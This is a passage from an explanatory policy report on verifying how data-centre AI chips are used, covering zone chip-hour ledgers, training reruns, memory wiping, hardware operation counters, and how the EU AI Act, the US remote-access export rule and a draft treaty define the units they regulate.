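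The code could also fake the training, for example by copying finished weights that someone had hidden in the training data. To prevent this, the verifier could require separate pieces of code for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, then replace the backward pass with one it knows to be correct. The operator might have to submit a second version of its code in this form, alongside the one it runs at full speed.

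Random starting weights and a random order of training data also make it harder to fake a history. But a random data order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in reinforcement learning. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may invent new attacks. Zone balances help a little, because faking a history may take a lot of computing, which the operator would have to hide.

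Cankaya also suggests a check called resource accounting. A verifier can learn from an exact rerun what the batch size was, what software was used and how the work was divided among chips. It could then use these details to simulate how busy the chips and their memory should have been, and compare that with the output they produced. This might expose an operator who falsely claims to have run its chips inefficiently. It would be less useful against calculations whose results the program discards, since these don't affect the output. The draft covers the idea only briefly, and the research behind it is unpublished.

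Cankaya also doubts that totals are enough. A verifier who knows the total number of training operations, or the split between training and inference, still doesn't know whether the operator used an approved model for a permitted purpose. The draft therefore aims for evidence that identifies every forward pass, which is far more detail than a chip-hour ledger needs.

### Work other than AI

GPUs also run physics simulations and screen possible drugs. If the verifier could not check such work, an operator could hide a training run by declaring it a simulation.

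The simplest solution is to move the work to ordinary processors, which the accounts don't cover. Some tasks could use neural networks instead, so that the verifier could check them like other AI work. Otherwise, the verifier could rerun a simulation between two saved states, or the calculations for a random selection from a list of candidate drugs. If the work isn't secret, the operator could show it to the verifier.

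The verifier could also try to classify the work as non-AI from its code, its data movements or the layout of the cluster. This is less demanding than a rerun, but the ledger would still need to include the number of chip-hours the work took.

### Wiping the memory

Computing leaves no stock, but a hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere. Cankaya proposes memory wiping as an optional way to erase them. The verifier fills a machine's memory and disks with random data, which the machine can't compress, and then asks the machine to return randomly chosen pieces within a time limit. A machine that kept a hidden checkpoint wouldn't have room for all the random data, so it would fail some of the requests.

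Wiping a 5,000-chip zone every week would limit any hidden run there to 840,000 chip-hours, provided no copy of the weights survived elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes to wipe and the disks several hours. Four hours of downtime would take up 2.4% of the zone's week. The operator would also have to reload its declared models, and the verifier would have to check that they matched earlier commitments.

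The wiping must cover other places where a copy could survive. A machine might fetch the random data from a neighbour in another zone and keep the hidden checkpoint in its own memory. Disconnecting the zone would prevent this. Timing might reveal it, because reading another server's memory takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 for local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

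### Counting operations inside the hardware

Petrie and Aarne propose to count operations at each accelerator and attach the count to the data it sends. A small secure processor would sit between the accelerator and the network, perhaps in a modified network card, inside an enclosure that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. The count would work as follows:

1. The operator switches the accelerator off and on to erase its memory, and the secure processor starts a new count at zero.
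2. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the processor attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate count for each source chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate counts, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

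The count travels with the data, so it continues across zone boundaries. The run that moved from zone A to zones B and C would end with a single log covering all three, and a signed certificate could accompany its checkpoints. The verifier would not have to rely on a run identifier written by the operator.

The count includes every operation that could have influenced a model, which may be many more than actually did. If 5,000 chips answer users' questions for 60 days, and each then sends one batch of rollouts to a training run, their logs could add far more to the run's count than the rollouts required. With each chip running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the logs would add about 10^25 operations, most of them from unrelated inference. Restarting the chips before they produce rollouts would avoid this but lose some time.

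An operator could disguise the results of an earlier run as fresh data from outside the system and restart the operation count from zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to confirm where outside data came from, or impose a delay. If the limit for one run were 10^26 operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10^27 through restarts would take at least 30 months.

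The processor also needs a reliable count from its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting it from counters in the chip, an analysis of the code the chip runs, or an estimate from power use. The power estimate would bring back the uncertainty of power metering. A reliable local count would give the verifier the total that Baker and colleagues' second method has to estimate.

### How much of this exists

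| | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya | Petrie and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | A framework and a list of research problems | Separate prototypes and first experiments on memory wiping | A prototype that measures power |
| Differences in reruns | Remove the causes, or model the variation statistically | Record the settings and imitate the rounding | Recompute small samples next to the chip |
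| Customers' secrets | Analyse the data on trusted machines and limit storage | Keep the data inside the operator's site | Check locally and export only signed claims |
| Jobs that cross zones | Check the whole run; no division into zones | Enlarge the monitored area, or record traffic between chips | Attach the counts to the data |

For inference, Cankaya's monitored area can be a pod of a few hundred accelerators. For training, it may have to cover every chip in the run, because the evidence for a single step is spread across all of them. A site could still keep its chip-hour accounts in smaller zones, but the verifier would need records from several zones for each check.

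Petrie and Aarne give the most detailed estimate of the remaining work. They expect a secure enclosure to take 2 to 10 person-years, the secure processor 12 to 44, and a reliable record of each chip's operations about 24. Programs that check whether the records comply with a rule would take 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 more for complicated ones. Combining the parts would take further work. Modified network cards could be added to existing machines. If chip makers instead built the functions into new accelerators, those would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development.

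## The boundaries drawn by laws and draft treaties

An operator has little reason to use any of these designs in its data centre unless a law or treaty requires it to keep accounts and specifies what those accounts must cover. Existing laws and draft treaties attach duties to a cluster, a model, a customer or a whole site.

### A cluster in one building

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to defining a physical unit of AI computing. Companies had to tell the US government where their large clusters were and how much computing power each contained. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if it met three conditions:

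- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- A network of over 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through one another.
- Together they could perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training, at their theoretical peak.

The threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15, so the hypothetical site with 20 zones would only just have qualified. The report on a cluster covered its capacity but not what the chips did.

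The network condition works rather like a zone boundary, because two halls joined by a slower link count as two clusters. An operator with 100,000 chips could have kept each half below the threshold by joining the halves with such a link.

The slower link would hardly have stopped the operator from training one model on both halves. At 100 gigabits a second, sending a gradient for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes 1.8 minutes. With a method such as DiLoCo, the halls might exchange data only every 500 steps, or every 83 minutes if a step takes ten seconds. If such methods work for models of that size, the exchanges would add about 2% to the training time. The definition also left open whether the speed meant that of one cable or the combined speed of all the cables between two halls.

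In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to turn the order into regular reporting. Companies would have reported every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal was based mainly on the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

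### A model, wherever it was trained

The EU AI Act attaches duties to the model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, however many data centres and months that involved. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so it seems to include reinforcement learning rollouts too, even if they ran on chips that normally serve users.

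In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission lets developers choose how to estimate the total. They can multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed and the utilisation, or they can work from the model itself:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six is the sum of two operations per weight in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four in the backward pass. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This formula leaves out recomputed steps, so the two methods agree only if the utilisation figure leaves them out too.

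The developer's estimate should be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the threshold. This margin is tolerable in a rule for deciding which models need extra scrutiny, but it would be far too large for a chip-hour ledger. On Lucid Computing's example run of 69 million chip-hours, it would be nearly 21 million chip-hours.

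Regulators also can't use the threshold to detect an unreported model. The developer estimates the computing used for one model and doesn't have to explain how it used its chips for the rest of the year.

### A customer's share of the chips

The newest of these laws uses the customer as its unit. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around US limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment on this interim rule until 19 January 2027.

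A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other restricted countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP measures peak speed and is calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch made the same estimate, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

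The 12 million threshold applies to the computing power rented to customers from restricted countries, not to the size of the data centre. The control covers a site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but not a site with 100,000 H100s and no customers from restricted countries.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the chips run. A customer that kept 750 H100s busy for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, but would have the same TPP as a customer that used the same chips for one afternoon.

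Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked to work as one pooled resource. The test is how the sites operate together, so a slow link would not necessarily separate them, although it could under the executive order.

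It's less clear whether an operator must add together the computing used by all its restricted customers. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing for "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it for "a" company and recommends a running total for each customer group. Twenty unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would have 1.6 million TPP apiece and 32 million combined. Morrison Foerster lists how the threshold aggregates computing as a key issue for public comments.

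The position of the boundary also matters under an older US control on chips supplied "for" a restricted company. BIS now says this control covers a company that remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute. Suppose a restricted company rents 3,000 of the 5,000 chips in one hall of a 20,000-chip site. It uses 60% of the hall but only 15% of the site, so it passes the threshold only if the hall counts as a data centre on its own.

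One exemption gives operators a reason to create zones by purpose. The licence requirement does not apply to computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software falls outside the exemption. An operator could dedicate a set of servers to recommendations to support its claim to the exemption. The supplier files the customer's name, the TPP and the checks it made, but nobody has to meter the servers, even though the same GPUs could run a chatbot the next day. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days.

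### The three-zone job under two laws

The training run that moved from zone A to zones B and C used 2.4 million chip-hours over 22 days. If its chips peak at 10^16 operations a second in 8-bit numbers and run at 40% utilisation, the EU law and the US export rule would give quite different figures for the run.

| | EU AI Act | US export rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | All the operations that went into the model | The speed of the chips provided to the customer |
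| First ten days, zone A | 1.4 × 10^25 operations | 320 million TPP |
| Next 12 days, zones B and C | 2.1 × 10^25 operations | 400 million TPP |
| Figure to compare with the threshold | The sum, 3.5 × 10^25 | 400 million TPP, the most provided at one time |
| Result | Over 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission if it offers the model in the EU | Over 12 million, but the supplier needs a licence under this control only if the chips serve a company from a restricted country |

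Checking a training run against the EU threshold requires the run identifier that the zone ledgers lacked, because someone has to add up the parts of the run. The US threshold can be checked without one, since 151 of these chips are enough to exceed it on the first morning. But the operator has to know who is behind the customer. Holland & Knight points out that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, and a chip-hour ledger would not show that connection.

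If zones B and C belonged to two unlinked data centres, they would count separately, at 160 million and 240 million TPP, and each would still be far over the US limit. The EU total would stay the same.

### Declared sites for nearly all AI chips

In 2025, MIRI, the research institute that tested traffic caps, published a draft international agreement that would have countries gather their AI chips into declared sites, where an international body could monitor them. Only clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100s could go unmonitored. That threshold is about one forty-seventh of the limit in the US export rule.

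Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations in 30 days. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take five years and 10^25 would take fifty. A single exempt cluster is therefore little use for training a large model, although it could run many small experiments. Someone would have to check that exempt clusters were separate, because a thousand working together would have 16,000 chips.

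The draft also aims to keep AI chips apart from other kinds of computing. This would make a site's power readings easier to interpret, and an operator could no longer attribute power or traffic missing from its AI accounts to other computing. The separation can't be complete, since every AI server needs some ordinary processors and storage.

MIRI also wants these chips kept away from military sites. A government with AI chips in a secret base could refuse inspectors for legitimate security reasons, and inspectors couldn't tell whether it was using those reasons to hide a violation. But armed forces use AI, so the proposal would require states to move valuable equipment to buildings that foreigners can inspect, which may be harder to negotiate than any of the meters.

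Zones could help with this inside a mixed site. If the AI chips were kept in a hall with its own entrance, power feed and network connection, inspectors would not need to enter the rest of the site. They would still need evidence that the rest contained no AI chips and that no unmetered cable ran into the hall. Without that evidence, the operator could use the uninspected part as a hidden cluster.

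### Do any of them require accounts for part of a site?

None of these four texts requires a balance of available, declared, idle and unaccounted chip-hours for each part of a site.

| Text | Unit | What someone must report or track | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A cluster in one data centre | Location and total computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A model | Estimated operations used to train it | In force |
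| US export rule | Computing for companies from restricted countries | Customers' ownership and the TPP they can use | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Sites and clusters with AI chips | The chips and how they are used | A proposal |

The US export rule comes closest in practice. Its control continues after delivery, so the operator needs authorisation if it later starts to provide that much computing to a restricted company. An operator can hardly know when that happens without a current record of which customer has which chips. Morrison Foerster says operators with several sites should consider whether to separate the computing for restricted customers from the rest. An operator that does so will have zones of a kind, drawn around customers instead of halls, but it won't have to show where every chip-hour went.

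Some of the reporting rules could supply entries for a chip ledger. The US rule requires suppliers to file monthly reports on certain shipments to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists their contents, including the product, quantity, TPP and date. The list has no serial numbers, so an inspector could compare totals but not match a report to a particular chip. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

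Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could help keep such a ledger current. Data centre operators can install this software to see which Nvidia GPUs they have, where they are and whether they are working properly. Its dashboard can group machines at one location into what Nvidia calls compute zones. It also displays readings such as power draw and utilisation, but these don't show what a chip computed or for whom, so a verifier could use the software to track chips' identity and location but not their use. The operator also chooses whether to install it and which machines to enrol, so a chip missing from its records might be one that the operator left out.

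### What finer accounts would reveal

A detailed ledger would give a rival government a lot of information about an AI company. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026 argues that this conflict between checking and secrecy is inherent in AI verification. It considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might want the chip inventory, the network layout, the utilisation and details of the work. The monitor could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

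Even summary figures reveal some sensitive information. Regular statements that a laboratory has complied could reveal the timing of its experiments, and records of failed chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitoring state could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

Smaller zones and shorter accounting periods expose more of the site's activity to the verifier. One monthly balance for the whole site gives the verifier 12 figures a year. Daily balances for 20 zones give 7,300, and hourly balances for 1,389 racks give about 12 million. The hourly rack balances would show when each training run started, grew, failed and resumed.

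The best reply is that a verifier can meter a zone at its boundary without access to the inside. Nuclear inspectors accept something similar in the special accounting areas around secret process steps. For the chip ledger, inspectors need to see devices and serial numbers but no software or data. A power meter on the hall's feed doesn't reveal the contents of anyone's messages. The operator could also draw the boundary to put its most sensitive equipment in one large zone with few measurement points.

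This reply is convincing for capacity but less so for use. A power meter must take at least two readings a second to detect training, and the same readings would let a rival follow the run's progress. A slower meter would keep that progress secret but couldn't detect training. The verifier also can't check declared use from outside a closed zone without records or reruns.

Equipment inside the site could do the comparison and release only the result. War on the Rocks proposes that a monitoring system separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. It calls this "filterability", and says that whether it can work against a state adversary "remains conjecture". Cankaya's trusted clusters follow the same principle, since they read the secret data and release little more than a pass or a fail.

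Deleting old readings would protect the operator against better analysis in the future. But a running total detects small losses that continue for months more effectively, so the verifier should at least keep each zone's monthly balance. Large zones and monthly totals seem easiest to negotiate, with more detailed readings locked up on site until a balance triggers an alarm.

### Who would read the meters

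Under the US export rule, data centres collect information from their customers and pass it to suppliers, and government inspectors don't have to take any measurements. In the EU, developers estimate their own training compute. Both arrangements can work when companies broadly cooperate, but neither provides an independent measurement that could show an operator's report to be wrong.

For a treaty, War on the Rocks describes a technical secretariat that both governments would run. Operators would have to produce records that nobody can alter unnoticed. The secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Managed access lets inspectors examine what they need while the operator covers or removes other sensitive items.

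A zone can also have several responsible parties. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how an earlier US rule, which BIS has rescinded, recognised that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing. The landlord may have the power readings while the chip owner has the serial numbers and only the customer knows the purpose of a job. If the law doesn't make one of them answer for the balance, each can truthfully say that someone else has the missing information.

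### What would follow an unexplained balance

Under the US export rule, if a foreign data centre can't or won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything. Holland & Knight explains that a supplier who doesn't is presumed to have known of the forbidden use. A zone law could similarly make the operator explain missing chip-hours above the agreed limit, instead of making the verifier prove what they were for.

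Penalising an operator for an unexplained gap would be harsh if the limit ignored measurement error. An honest site with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate would have such a gap every 20 months on average, and would be punished for bad luck. It would be fairer to penalise an operator for missing a deadline to produce its records or for refusing an inspection. The EU already makes this distinction to some extent, since the Commission can fine a developer for failing to supply information it requests.

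Governments would also need to agree on the number of inspections. According to War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Governments would face the same choice with zones. Twelve sites that followed the rules would produce about seven false alarms a year if each had monthly balances with a 5% false-alarm rate, and inspecting every alarm would use up all seven inspections the United States wanted.

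A sensible procedure would therefore begin with easier steps. The verifier could check the meter and the dates servers moved, then ask for that zone's committed records, then rerun a larger sample of its declared work. It would inspect only if the gap remained. Each step needs a deadline to prevent a delay like the one at THORP. MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country can demand access to a site it suspects.

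A War on the Rocks article recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next. A commercial data centre could write some of those consequences into its contracts. Katten advises operators to reserve the right to audit customers, suspend their service and end the agreement. A state that runs its own cluster has no such contract, so the other parties could apply only the pressure the treaty allowed.

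### What compliance would cost

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for a complete zone scheme. The estimates for parts of one are modest. Tapping a data centre's internal traffic, for example, is estimated to cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's value. These estimates leave out the cost of staff to keep the ledgers and of moving chips out of mixed or military sites.

Customer checks already add costs. Holland & Knight expects the US rule to place a significant burden on chip makers, cloud companies and data centres, and even lenders may have to examine a project's customers. An operator that tracks each customer's chips for this rule would already have part of a zone ledger, so dividing its cluster into zones might add less cost.

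Investigations could cost more than the equipment if they stop the chips. Closing a 5,000-chip zone for a day wastes 120,000 chip-hours, or $360,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If the zone is part of a 32,000-chip training run that can't continue without it, the loss is 768,000 chip-hours, or $2.3 million. An operator could avoid most of this loss if the law let the chips keep working while the verifier examined records that the operator had already committed to.
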